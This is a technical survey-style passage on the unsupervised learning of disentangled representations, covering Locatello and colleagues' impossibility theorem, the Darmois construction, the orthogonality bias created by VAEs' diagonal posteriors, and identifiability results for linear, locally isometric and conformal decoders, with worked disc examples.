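Roth and colleagues found that β-VAE with the support penalty did better than the support penalty alone at every level of correlation on 3D Shapes and dSprites. Some pressure towards an independent prior therefore still helped, though part of the gain may come from having a second weight to tune. On MPI3D, however, the best weight for the prior was zero.

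## Why independent factors cannot be identified from data alone

When the true factors are correlated, the correct code has dependent dimensions, so a test of independence can reject it. Even when the factors are independent, a code can have a total correlation of zero and keep all the information in the images without separating the factors, as the mixed code for the discs' two positions and two sizes does. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that factors with continuous values always allow infinitely many such codes.

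### The theorem

Let z = (z₁, …, z_d) be the vector of true factors, with d at least two, and let its density be a product, p(z) = ∏ p(z_i). The theorem guarantees infinitely many one-to-one maps f, each from the support of z onto itself, with two properties:

$$P(z\le u)=P(f(z)\le u)\quad\text{for all } u$$

$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j}\neq 0\quad\text{for all } i, j \text{ and almost every } u$$

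Here z ≤ u means that the inequality holds in every coordinate, so by the first property f(z) has the same joint distribution as z, and its coordinates are therefore independent. By the second property, all entries of the Jacobian of f, the matrix of its partial derivatives, are non-zero except perhaps on a set of points with probability zero, so a change in any single factor changes every coordinate of f(z). For a disentangled code, the Jacobian would have just one non-zero entry in each row and column.

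Independence cannot determine the order or scale of the factors, but this ambiguity is harmless. For example, if position and size are independent, so are position and the logarithm of size. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, therefore count a method as successful if it recovers the factors up to reordering and a separate invertible function for each one. The maps in the theorem create a more serious ambiguity because each new coordinate depends on all the factors.

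### The proof as a recipe

A set of independent standard Gaussian variables has the same distribution after any rotation. The proof carries this symmetry over to every other factorised density, in four steps:

1. Replace each factor by its rank, F_i(u_i), which is the probability that the factor is at or below its current value. The ranks are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each rank by the standard Gaussian value that has that rank. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, this is Φ⁻¹(F_i(u_i)). The results are independent standard Gaussians.
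3. Multiply the vector by an orthogonal matrix A that has no zero entries. An orthogonal matrix rotates the vector, possibly with a reflection. The covariance matrix becomes AAᵀ, which is the identity, so the new coordinates are again independent standard Gaussians.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, one coordinate at a time. Each coordinate gets back the distribution of the original factor, and the coordinates stay independent because nothing in this step combines them.

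Write T_i(u) = Φ⁻¹(F_i(u)) for the first two steps together. The whole map is then

$$f_i(u)=T_i^{-1}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{d}A_{ij}\,T_j(u_j)\Big)$$

and the chain rule gives its derivatives:

$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j}=A_{ij}\,\frac{T_j'(u_j)}{T_i'(f_i(u))}$$

The slopes of T_i and T_j are positive almost everywhere and A has no zero entries, so the derivative is nonzero almost everywhere.

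It remains to show that such matrices exist in every dimension. Locatello and colleagues use a Householder matrix, A = I − 2vvᵀ, which reflects a vector in the plane perpendicular to the unit vector v. They pick any α between 0 and ½, set v₁² = α, and give the other entries of v equal squares that add up to 1 − α. With three factors and α = 0.2, the matrix is

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.57&-0.57\\-0.57&0.2&-0.8\\-0.57&-0.8&0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

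For the disc's position, size and hue, each new coordinate would be a weighted sum of all three on the Gaussian scale. Each value of α gives a different matrix, which is why the family is infinite. (The printed proof leaves out the 2 in the off-diagonal entries, but the argument only needs them to be non-zero.)

When the factors are standard Gaussians, each T_i is the identity and f is just the matrix A. The usual VAE prior is therefore the easiest case for the theorem, because any rotation of the latent vector leaves the prior unchanged.

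### Two uniform factors and a 45-degree rotation

Let the disc's position and size be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let A be a rotation by 45 degrees. If t₁ and t₂ are the Gaussian values for position and size, A maps them to (t₁ − t₂)/√2 and (t₁ + t₂)/√2.

Take a disc with position 0.9 and size 0.5. The Gaussian values with these ranks are 1.28 and 0. The rotation turns them into 0.91 and 0.91, and the rank of 0.91 is 0.82, so both codes are 0.82. A disc of the same size at position 0.1 has 0.18 for both codes. The same calculation for other discs gives:

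| Position | Size | First code | Second code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

Moving the disc to the right raises both codes, and enlarging it lowers the first and raises the second. The two codes are still independent and uniform, as position and size are, and together they determine both factors exactly.

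The Gaussian steps are needed because rotating the uniform values directly would give the diamond from the support-penalty example, whose coordinates are dependent. Stretching the square into a Gaussian cloud before the rotation and squeezing it back afterwards gives the square again.

The mixing is easy to see with labels for position and size. Each code has ½ ln 2 (about 0.35) nats of mutual information with each factor, so the mutual information gap is zero.

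The theorem's condition for complete entanglement, a Jacobian without zeros, is weaker than the name suggests. A rotation by one degree meets it, but on the Gaussian scale each code would then be 0.9998 times its own factor plus or minus 0.017 times the other, too little mixing to notice in practice. The theorem still matters because the family also contains the 45-degree rotation, where each code depends equally on both factors, and the distribution is the same at every angle.

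### Why better measurement cannot help

Every measure of dependence in the preceding sections is a function of the distribution of the latent vectors. If we ignore the encoder's noise, the separate code and the mixed code have the same distribution, so each measure has the same value for both. The total correlation, dual total correlation, covariances, and Lancaster and Streitberg interactions are all zero. Even the support penalty of Roth and colleagues, which detects a direct rotation of the square, is the same for both codes, because both fill the whole square. More images or a better estimator would make the estimates more precise but would not distinguish the two codes.

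The same is true of the images themselves. Suppose that a decoder renders a disc from its position and size. A second decoder could take the mixed codes, recover position and size by applying the inverse of f, and then render the disc in the same way. Both decoders draw their inputs from the same prior and produce the same images with the same probabilities:

$$P(x)=\int p(x\mid z)\,p(z)\,dz=\int p(x\mid \hat z)\,p(\hat z)\,d\hat z,\qquad \hat z=f(z)$$

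A learning algorithm given only the images receives the same data whichever decoder produced them, so it has no basis for returning different representations. If its representation separates the coordinates of z, each of its dimensions mixes the coordinates of ẑ, and vice versa. The representation must therefore be entangled with respect to at least one of the two models.

In supervised learning, enough data usually resolves this kind of ambiguity. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer et al., 2020) gives the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which approaches the right answer as the number of labelled examples grows. In unsupervised learning of independent factors, the ambiguity remains even with infinitely many images.

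The second decoder may seem contrived, since nobody would choose to describe discs by the mixed codes instead of by position and size. Gresele and colleagues make this objection precise. The map f depends on the exact distribution of the factors, so a decoder that undoes f has to be tuned to that distribution, and they argue that natural processes are not tuned in this way. This is a good reason to prefer the first decoder, but it is an assumption about how images are produced, and we cannot confirm it from the images alone.

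### The Darmois construction

Statisticians knew of this ambiguity long before VAEs. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover original sources from observed mixtures by finding a transformation that makes the outputs independent. For example, it might try to separate individual voices using recordings from several microphones in a room full of speakers. If the mixing is linear and at most one source is Gaussian, this recovers the sources up to their order and scale. A linear transformation cannot turn non-Gaussian sources into Gaussians, so a rotation that mixes them leaves detectable dependence, as when a uniform square is rotated into a diamond.

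Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that independent factors cannot be identified when the mixing can be any nonlinear function, because there are always infinitely many solutions that differ by more than order and scale. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) cites that paper for two general ways of building false solutions. One applies maps that preserve the distribution, as in the recipe above. The other is a construction by the statistician Georges Darmois, which Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, date to 1952.

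The Darmois construction works directly on the observed variables and needs no knowledge of the sources. It takes the variables one at a time and replaces each by its rank among cases that agree on all the earlier ones:

$$y_i=P(X_i\le x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),\qquad i=1,\dots,n$$

Among cases with the same values of the earlier variables, the rank y_i of x_i is uniform between 0 and 1. This holds whatever those values are, so all the y_i are independent. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) compares this construction to Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which makes a set of vectors perpendicular by correcting them one by one.

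For example, suppose the disc's centre c is uniform between 20 and 40 pixels from the left of the image, and its radius r is uniform between 5 and 15 pixels. We observe only the disc's left edge, c − r, and its right edge, c + r. Both are linear mixtures of two non-Gaussian sources, so linear ICA would recover the centre and the radius.

The first Darmois component is the rank of the left edge among all the discs. For a given left edge, the right edge depends only on the radius, so the second component is the rank of the radius among discs with the same left edge. For example, a disc with centre 28 and radius 8 has its left edge at 20. Half of all discs have a left edge further to the left, so the first component is 0.5. Discs with this left edge are equally likely to have any radius from 5 to 15, so the second component is 0.3.

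Suppose the disc now moves ten pixels to the right and keeps its size. Its left edge is at 30, further right than for 94% of the discs. Since the centre cannot be further right than 40, a disc with this left edge has a radius between 5 and 10, and the components are 0.94 and 0.6. Changing only the position has therefore changed both components.

Starting with the right edge gives another pair of independent components. We can start with any smooth function of the two edges and construct a second component independent of it, as long as some second function forms an invertible pair with the first. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this result absurd, because if independence is the only test, any observed variable could count as one of the sources.

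Assumptions about each source's distribution do not help either. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that we can transform each uniform component to have any distribution, including that of a true source. Assuming that the sources are non-Gaussian, which is enough in the linear case, therefore does not help in the nonlinear case.

The construction produces independent components even when the true factors are dependent. Altitude and temperature, which have a correlation of −0.8, become the rank of a place's altitude and the rank of its temperature among places at the same altitude. A place one standard deviation above the average altitude and 0.2 standard deviations below the average temperature gets 0.84 for both, so it is high and warm for its height. If the construction starts with temperature instead, the components are the rank of the temperature (0.42) and the rank of the altitude among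 places with the same temperature (0.92). The components in each pair are exactly independent of each other, but neither pair consists of altitude and temperature.

### What the 2019 theorem added

The paper appeared online in 2018 and at a conference in 2019, and little of its mathematics was new. Zhang and Chan had already described the central construction in *Minimal Nonlinear Distortion Principle for Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2008). They transform independent variables into Gaussians, multiply them by an orthogonal matrix, and apply any function to each coordinate. They concluded that nobody can recover the sources without prior knowledge of the mixing. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe the later theorem as a slight variation on Darmois. In his thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), Locatello credits Olivier Bachem, a co-author of the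 2019 paper, with the first sketch of the result.

Locatello and colleagues acknowledge the earlier results and describe their main novelty as explicitly constructing two completely entangled latent spaces. The Darmois construction alone does not guarantee entanglement, because it starts from the observed variables and how much it mixes the factors depends on the data. If each observed variable is one of the factors, the construction returns each factor's rank, which is a perfectly disentangled code. Locatello and colleagues' theorem starts from the factors and provides, for any factorised density, alternatives in which every coordinate depends on every factor.

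The theorem also uses the terms in which machine learning researchers already described the problem, a factorised prior and a decoder. It shows that a model with exactly the right prior and a perfect fit to the data may still have the wrong latent variables. This was intuitive for Gaussian priors, which are rotationally symmetric, but Locatello and colleagues stress that it also holds for uniform and other distributions without that symmetry.

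### The limits of the claim

The theorem covers factorised priors only, although Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for others. Gresele and colleagues point out that the Darmois construction supplies one, since it turns any density into a uniform one. We can apply it to the dependent factors, mix the resulting uniform variables with the recipe, and then undo the construction. If a and t are the standardised altitude and temperature, one such map gives

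$$\hat a=-0.24\,a-1.18\,t,\qquad \hat t=1.18\,a+1.65\,t$$

Both new variables have variance one, and their correlation is −0.8, so the pair has exactly the same Gaussian distribution as altitude and temperature. Replacing the independent prior with the correct correlated one would remove the penalty on the right code, but would not distinguish it from the new pair.

The theorem also requires a density, so it does not apply to factors that take only a few values. Suppose that 30% of discs are on the left and, independently, 20% are large. The four kinds of image then have probabilities 0.06, 0.24, 0.14 and 0.56. Only the true arrangement fits them into a two-by-two table with independent rows and columns, so independence identifies the factors. If both factors are instead split 50/50, all four probabilities are 1/4, so every arrangement fits and the mixed code is possible. The benchmark data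 sets in the study by Locatello and colleagues resemble this second case, because every value of a factor is equally common.

The result also requires the images to be independent samples from one distribution, with no time order and no additional variable recorded alongside them. The decoder must be unrestricted, because the rival model needs a decoder that undoes f before it renders the image. If we have reason to exclude such decoders, we may be able to rule out the rival model.

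Locatello and colleagues say that unsupervised disentanglement requires inductive biases in both the models and the data sets. A bias in the model leads training to some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. This helps only if those solutions include the true factors of the data set, which is an assumption about the data.

### Readings that go too far

Some summaries of the theorem leave out these conditions. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) write that their findings challenge a widely accepted result that unsupervised disentanglement is unachievable. Their proof assumes that each factor changes the image in a direction perpendicular to the changes from the other factors, and that those directions vary in a way that meets a technical condition. For independent factors, it also assumes that at most one is Gaussian.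 These assumptions restrict the decoder and the data, so the proof is compatible with the theorem. Elsewhere in the paper, Simon and colleagues correctly describe the theorem as ruling out unsupervised disentanglement without strong inductive biases.

Locatello and colleagues also overstate the result in their 2020 commentary when they write that, even with infinite data, "no model can find a disentangled representation" from samples of P(x) alone. Training can produce a disentangled representation, and some of their own models came close on 3D Shapes. The theorem shows that no method can succeed for every possible generative model, and that no test can always recognise success from the images alone. It does not give the probability that a particular method will fail on a particular data set.

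Locatello and colleagues state in their original paper that the theorem does not necessarily make unsupervised disentanglement "an impossible endeavour in practice", because real generative processes may have structure that a suitable bias could exploit. Their commentary adds that some models may naturally converge to the true factors rather than to a mixture of them.

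## Why variational autoencoders sometimes disentangle anyway

By the impossibility theorem, a code that separates the factors and a rotated code that mixes them fit a VAE's Gaussian prior equally well. Yet VAEs trained without labels on simple image sets often encode position in one dimension and size in another. Almost every rotation mixes the factors, so this would hardly ever happen if training did not favor some rotations over others.

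Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, explained where the preference comes from. They proved that a rotation also leaves the VAE's lower bound unchanged, provided that the encoder's noise rotates along with the code. A standard encoder usually cannot rotate its noise this way, because its covariance matrix is diagonal, which makes the noise independent across the latent dimensions. Rotating noise that is larger in one dimension than in another would make it correlated. Researchers probably adopted diagonal covariances because they require less computation, hence the "by accident" in the title.

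### What a rotation costs

Let J be the decoder's Jacobian at the encoder's mean, and let c_j be its j-th column, which describes how the image changes when latent dimension j changes slightly. The encoder adds noise ε_j with variance σ_j² to each dimension. If the noise is small, it changes the decoded image by about Jε, and because the noise is independent across dimensions, the average squared error is

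$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\varepsilon\|^2=\sum_j \sigma_j^2\,\|c_j\|^2$$

Less noise would reduce the reconstruction error but raise the KL term. In the dimensions that the model uses, σ_j² is far below one, so the noise affects the KL term almost entirely through −Σ ln σ_j. Rolínek and colleagues tested this simplification on five data sets, and the simplified KL term stayed within 3% of the exact value for at least the last 90% of training. For a given KL penalty, the product of the σ_j is therefore fixed, and the encoder can only vary how the noise is divided among the dimensions.

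Consider a linear decoder with two outputs, x = (4z₁, z₂), where z₁ is the disc's position and z₂ is its size. A change in position affects the output four times as much as the same change in size. Let σ₁σ₂ = 0.01, which contributes 4.6 nats to the KL term. We can compare this code with one rotated by 45 degrees, whose decoder first undoes the rotation:

| | Separate code | Rotated code |
|---|---|---|
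| Squared column lengths | 16 and 1 | 8.5 and 8.5 |
| Best noise variances | 0.0025 and 0.04 | 0.01 and 0.01 |
| Squared error from the noise | 0.08 | 0.17 |

The separate code adds little noise to position, where noise increases the error most, and more to size. In the rotated code, both dimensions affect position equally, so the encoder can keep position accurate only by reducing the noise in both. For the same KL penalty, the rotated code's error is more than twice as large.

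In general, with the best division of the noise, the error depends only on the product of the column lengths. That product is never smaller than the volume of the box spanned by the columns, and it equals the volume only when the columns are orthogonal (at right angles). Rotating the latent space does not change the volume but can change the product. In the example, the volume stays at 4 while the product rises from 4 to 8.5. Training therefore favours the rotation that makes the columns orthogonal.

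If position and size affected the output equally, the columns of this linear decoder would stay orthogonal after any rotation, so every rotation would work equally well. The mechanism therefore relies on the factors having unequal effects. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the data vary along them, also relies on such differences.

### From local orthogonality to an exact identity

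For nonlinear decoders, Rolínek and colleagues approximate the decoder by its Jacobian around each encoded image. They hold the KL term and the error of the noiseless reconstruction fixed, and minimise the error caused by the noise over all rotations and noise variances. They prove that every local minimum is global and that the columns of every Jacobian are orthogonal there. However, the theorem covers a simplified problem, which minimises the sum of the logarithms of the errors instead of the errors themselves. It also allows any rotation at each image, whereas a real network has to produce all of them with one set of weights.

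Orthogonal columns also do not determine the alignment when the stretches are equal. In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) acknowledged that the earlier argument was incomplete on this point. They proved that in a simplified linear VAE, the latent axes match the principal components, up to order and sign.

Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, worked out the effect on the VAE's lower bound. They assume that images and latent vectors have the same number of dimensions, that the decoder is invertible, and that the encoder can represent any function. As the decoder's assumed noise shrinks, the encoder's mean approaches the exact inverse of the decoder, and the bound approaches

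$$\log p(x)-\Big(\sum_j\ln\|c_j\|-\ln|\det J|\Big)$$

The expression in brackets is zero if the columns are orthogonal and positive otherwise. In the linear example, it is zero for the separate code and ln 8.5 − ln 4 = 0.75 nats for the rotated one, although both give the images the same probability. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the bound depends on the kind of encoder as well as on the distribution of the images. The bound favours the orthogonal decoder even if the true factors do not have orthogonal effects.

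The penalty also applies to the mixed code for two uniform factors. Suppose position and size change the image equally fast and in perpendicular directions. Because the prior is Gaussian, the decoder has to convert Gaussian values back into uniform ones, and that conversion is steep near zero and flat in the tails. The decoder therefore stretches the two directions by different amounts at almost every point. Averaged over the prior, rotating the Gaussian values by 45 degrees adds a penalty of about 0.31 nats per image. A VAE's training objective can therefore distinguish the two codes, which the independence tests cannot do. The difference is small next to reconstruction errors of around 45 on dSprites, which may be one reason why the random seed matters so much.

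In *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2026, first circulated in 2024), Allen disputes the proof by Reizinger and colleagues. One step assumes that the difference between two squared lengths is never larger than the squared length of their difference. The step is invalid because, for the numbers 2 and 1, the difference of squares is 3 and the square of the difference is 1. Allen also objects that they drop a term with higher derivatives. This objection is harder to judge because their assumptions bound the decoder's second derivatives. The formula may still be right. It is correct for linear decoders, and when Reizinger and colleagues fixed a nonlinear decoder and trained only the encoder, the bound approached the penalised likelihood as the noise shrank.

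Allen starts instead from an exact condition on the best Gaussian encoder. If Σ is its covariance matrix for image x, d(z) the decoder's output, s² the decoder's noise variance and H the decoder's second derivatives, then

$$\Sigma^{-1}=I+\frac{1}{\beta s^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\Big(J^\top J-(x-d(z))^\top H\Big)$$

The off-diagonal entries of JᵀJ are the inner products of different columns of J, so they are all zero when the columns are orthogonal. An encoder with a full covariance matrix can satisfy the equation for any decoder. An encoder with a diagonal covariance matrix can only match the diagonal entries, so training favors a decoder that makes the off-diagonal entries on the right-hand side zero.

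This does not guarantee orthogonal columns, because the equation constrains only an average over the encoder's noise, and the two terms inside the average could cancel. Allen therefore assumes that both terms are diagonal at every point near the encoder's mean. The columns are then orthogonal, and to a first approximation the stretch along each dimension does not depend on the other dimensions. Allen proves that these two properties hold exactly when the decoder's distribution over images splits into independent factors, one for each latent dimension. The fact that the equation constrains the average but not each point could help to explain why VAEs disentangle unreliably.

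The equation may also explain why a β above one helps. Raising β has the same effect as assuming more decoder noise, which widens the encoder's distributions and so extends the pressure towards orthogonality over more of the latent space. However, Reizinger and colleagues' theory is most accurate when the noise is small. Allen tested a compromise on dSprites, lowering β from 1 to 0.001 during training, and got both sharp reconstructions and good disentanglement.

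### Normalising flows

VAEs penalise total correlation as well as non-orthogonal columns, so their success alone does not show which one matters. Normalising flows help to separate the two. A flow is an invertible network that maps each observation to a latent vector of the same size, which makes the likelihood exactly computable. Its average loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\log p(x)=H(x)+TC(z)+\sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big)$$

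where H(x) is the entropy of the data, which training cannot change. Simon and colleagues point out that a flow therefore faces the same pressure towards independent dimensions as a VAE. But it has no encoder noise, so nothing favours one rotation over another.

They tested this on synthetic data with six independent factors and a true decoder with orthogonal columns. They trained one flow with the ordinary loss and another with that loss plus the penalty from the bracketed expression above.

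| Model | Mutual information gap | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| Flow | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Plain VAE | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Flow with orthogonality penalty | 0.61 | 0.89 |

The two flows fitted the data about equally well, so fit does not explain the difference. The test does give the penalty an advantage, because the data satisfy its assumption by construction. β-TCVAE, which differs from the plain VAE mainly in its larger weight on total correlation, also did better. Pressure towards independence therefore seems to help a model already biased towards orthogonal columns, but the ordinary flow shows that it is not enough by itself.

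### Replacing the diagonal posterior

Simon and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment. They took a β-VAE and replaced its diagonal Gaussian posterior with a flow, which can produce correlated and non-Gaussian noise. The prior, the rest of the architecture and the training procedure stayed the same. These are average scores over 10 seeds:

| Data set | Score | Diagonal posterior | Flow posterior |
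|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Mutual information gap | 0.107 | 0.044 |
| dSprites | DCI disentanglement | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| dSprites | Kim and Mnih's score | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 3D Shapes | Mutual information gap | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 3D Shapes | DCI disentanglement | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| 3D Shapes | Kim and Mnih's score | 0.84 | 0.71 |

All the scores were lower with a flow posterior than with a diagonal one, although the drop in Kim and Mnih's score on dSprites was only about half the spread between seeds. On 3D Shapes, the spread of the DCI score fell from 0.30 to 0.04. Some models with a diagonal posterior did very well and others did poorly, while those with a flow posterior consistently did poorly.

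Simon and colleagues argue that a more flexible posterior can match the prior better, so the scores should have risen if independence were what mattered. But the flow may have changed more than the orthogonality:

- **Information:** A flow posterior might lead the model to store less about the image, or to use fewer dimensions, and either would lower the scores. Simon and colleagues do not report the reconstruction errors, which would help to check this.
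- **Optimisation:** Flows add layers and can be harder to train, and a value of β that suits a diagonal posterior may not suit a flow.
- **Scoring:** Most scores need one vector per image. The mean of a Gaussian is an obvious choice, but a flow posterior may have several peaks, and its mean can lie between them.

They also did not measure whether the decoder's columns became less orthogonal. *From Core to Detail* (2026) computes a suitable measure for both VAEs and flows. The measure is zero only when the columns are orthogonal, and it does not change when a column is rescaled.

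Older experiments with a smaller change make these alternatives less likely. Rolínek and colleagues gave a β-VAE a full covariance matrix, which keeps the posterior Gaussian but allows correlated noise. On dSprites, its score on a variant of the mutual information gap fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an ordinary autoencoder. Their measure of how misaligned the decoder's Jacobian is with the latent axes rose from 0.76 to 1.73, almost as high as the 1.86 of a random decoder. When they retrained the same β-VAE many times, for 10, 30 or 50 epochs, the models with better-aligned Jacobians tended to score higher.

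Allen compared the two kinds of Gaussian posterior at several values of β, with five runs for each setting. On dSprites, disentanglement generally rose with β for diagonal posteriors but showed no clear trend for full ones, so a poorly chosen β probably doesn't explain the difference. On CelebA, reconstructions were about equally good with both posteriors, which suggests the full ones did not lose much information.

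Capacity is harder to separate from orthogonality. *Beyond Diagonal Covariance* (2025) derives a result similar to that of Reizinger and colleagues and concludes that a diagonal posterior severely restricts the decoder. A flexible posterior removes that restriction, so some of the capacity it adds is the freedom to use a decoder whose columns are not orthogonal.

Zietlow and colleagues avoided the problem by changing the data rather than the models. They slightly altered each image in dSprites and 3D Shapes, keeping every factor intact but changing the directions in which similar images vary most. The scores of the leading VAE-based methods dropped sharply. A contrastive method, which learns from the order of images in time and has no diagonal posterior, did as well as before. The VAEs' capacity and training, the factors, and the factors' independence all stayed the same, so none of these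 can explain the drop.

### Why the effect fades on complex data

The mechanism finds the true factors only if they change the image in orthogonal directions. The disc's position and size meet this condition. Moving the disc to the right brightens pixels along its right edge and darkens pixels along its left edge, while enlarging it brightens pixels all around the edge. If we multiply the two changes pixel by pixel and add up the results, the left and right sides cancel.

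The same discs can be described by their left edge and their radius. Enlarging a disc while keeping its left edge fixed mostly brightens pixels on its right side, and moving the disc to the right brightens them too, so these two changes are not orthogonal. Even if the left edge and the radius were independent in the data, the diagonal posterior would favour the centre and the radius. There is little reason to expect the factors that vary in photographs to have orthogonal effects. For example, turning a head and moving a lamp both shift the shadows on a face.

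Even simple data sets only partly meet the condition. Zietlow and colleagues argue that VAEs succeed on dSprites and 3D Shapes because the factors happen to line up with the directions of greatest local variation. Reizinger and colleagues guess that the data sets in Locatello and colleagues' study did not have orthogonal effects. Both could be partly right, because position in dSprites suits the mechanism, while shape has only three values and orientation is ambiguous, since a square looks the same after a quarter turn. In their own image experiment, Reizinger and colleagues left out shape and rotation and kept horizontal and vertical position, size and colour. Their best plain VAE recovered all four, with correlations between 0.93 and 0.996. In a synthetic experiment, recovery got worse when they added a linear map that made the columns less orthogonal.

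The KL penalty may also keep factors that change few pixels out of the code, such as eye colour in a photograph of a face. With too few latent dimensions, the model has to drop factors or combine them. Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation*, analysed VAEs for data with distinct classes, such as the structures seen under a microscope. The posterior's covariance can line up the regions for different classes with the latent axes, but Kalinin warns that this alone does not separate the physical factors.

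The effect partly holds for photographs. In Allen's CelebA models, the Jacobian columns for the dimensions in use were visibly closer to orthogonal with diagonal posteriors than with full covariance matrices. Single dimensions in the diagonal models changed the background shade, the direction of the face or the lighting, while the full-covariance models separated such features less clearly. The matrices of second derivatives showed little structure with either posterior, though Allen suspects that estimating them reliably would take more samples.

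## Assumptions under which the factors can be recovered

A VAE's diagonal posterior favours some rotations of the latent space over others, but nothing guarantees that the favoured one separates the true factors. Theorists have therefore looked for conditions under which the images determine the factors, apart from their order and a separate rescaling of each. The impossibility proof constructs alternative codes by converting each factor to a Gaussian variable, rotating these variables together, and having the decoder undo the rotation. A proof that the factors can be recovered must exclude these alternatives by assuming either a restricted decoder or training information beyond unlabelled images.

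### Linear mixing

The oldest result underlies linear ICA. If x = Az for an invertible matrix A, independent factors are identifiable when at most one of them is Gaussian. In *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf credit this result to a 1994 paper by Pierre Comon.

For uniform factors, the map in the impossibility proof is nonlinear. A decoder that undoes it must also be nonlinear, so assuming a linear decoder rules it out. The remaining alternatives mix the factors with a matrix, and the mixtures stay independent only if the mixed factors are Gaussian. The factors can still be recovered when only one is Gaussian, because a rotation that keeps the mixtures independent needs at least two Gaussian factors.

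Linear ICA algorithms find the factors by looking for non-Gaussian directions. They first transform the data so that every direction has variance one, which leaves only an unknown rotation. They can then measure how far each direction is from Gaussian by its excess kurtosis, which is the average fourth power minus three. It is 0 for a Gaussian variable and −1.2 for a uniform one. With two uniform factors, the excess kurtosis is −0.75 in a direction at 30 degrees to one of them and −0.6 at 45 degrees. The factors lie along the directions where it is furthest from zero.

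### Local isometry

Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, allow nonlinear decoders but require that a small change in the latent vector always changes the image by the same distance. For the decoder's Jacobian J, this means

$$J^\top J = I$$

so the columns are perpendicular and have length one. This condition is called local isometry. The factors need not satisfy it in their original units, because the theorem lets us rescale each factor separately and then mix them linearly. The rescaled factors must be independent and non-Gaussian enough for linear ICA.

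If two decoders produce the same images and both satisfy local isometry, the map between their latent vectors preserves all small distances, so it must be one fixed rotation, possibly with a reflection, plus a shift. The map in the impossibility proof does not preserve small distances. Suppose that the disc's position and size satisfy local isometry, and take the disc with position 0.9 and size 0.5, whose mixed codes are both 0.82. Raising the first code by a small amount δ moves the disc by 0.47δ and shrinks it by 1.07δ, a combined change of 1.16δ. Raising the second by δ moves the disc by 0.47δ and enlarges it by 1.07δ. If the mixed codes also satisfied local isometry, both changes would have length δ and the angle between them would be 90 degrees, not about 132.

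The proof combines two existing algorithms, Hessian eigenmaps and FastICA. Hessian eigenmaps finds each image's nearest neighbours and applies PCA to each neighbourhood to get local coordinates. It then looks for functions over the whole data set that are linear in these coordinates. With infinitely many images, this recovers the latent vector up to a linear map. FastICA, a linear ICA algorithm, then removes that map.

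Horan and colleagues tested the method on ten sets of images, each with two factors drawn from uniform distributions. Eight of the sets came from an image generator, including one of cats that varied in pose and fur colour. For the cats, the mean correlation with the true factors was 0.97, compared with 0.39 for one of the autoencoders. Across the eight sets, the autoencoders did no better than PCA. Hessian eigenmaps took about six seconds per set, while training an autoencoder took over an hour. However, the autoencoders were not carefully tuned, and 3,000 images for two factors is a very dense sample. Horan and colleagues warn that this kind of algorithm can give wrong results on sparser samples.

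A real decoder will not satisfy the condition exactly. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2025) proves that a decoder close to a local isometry still determines the latent variables up to a linear map and a small error. It also shows that some other identifiability results fail under arbitrarily small violations of their assumptions.

### Conformal maps and orthogonal columns

The images of a single disc do not satisfy local isometry. A disc of radius 15 has an edge three times as long as a disc of radius 5, so if the edges are slightly blurred, moving the larger disc by one pixel changes the image about √3 (1.7) times as much. No choice of units for position and size removes this difference.

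Increasing a disc's radius by one pixel changes the image √2 times as much as moving the disc by one pixel, whatever its radius. The two changes are perpendicular, and with suitable units for size they are also equally large at every position and radius, although both grow with the radius. A decoder with this property is called conformal. It preserves angles but can stretch some regions of the latent space more than others.

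Buchholz and colleagues proved that independent factors are identifiable when the decoder is conformal, meaning that it preserves angles. With three or more factors, the result requires that at most one factor be Gaussian and that the densities meet a mild condition. With two factors, each must have a bounded range and a density that stays between two positive limits. If two conformal decoders generate the same data, the map between their latent vectors is also conformal. In three or more dimensions, a theorem of Liouville shows that a conformal map can only combine shifts, rotations, uniform scaling and inversion in a sphere. The map in the impossibility proof does not preserve angles, so it is not one of these combinations.

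If the decoder may also rescale each factor separately, excluding Gaussian factors is not enough, because such a decoder could turn two uniform factors into Gaussian ones and then rotate them. The theorem therefore also excludes data that two Gaussian factors and a conformal decoder could have produced.

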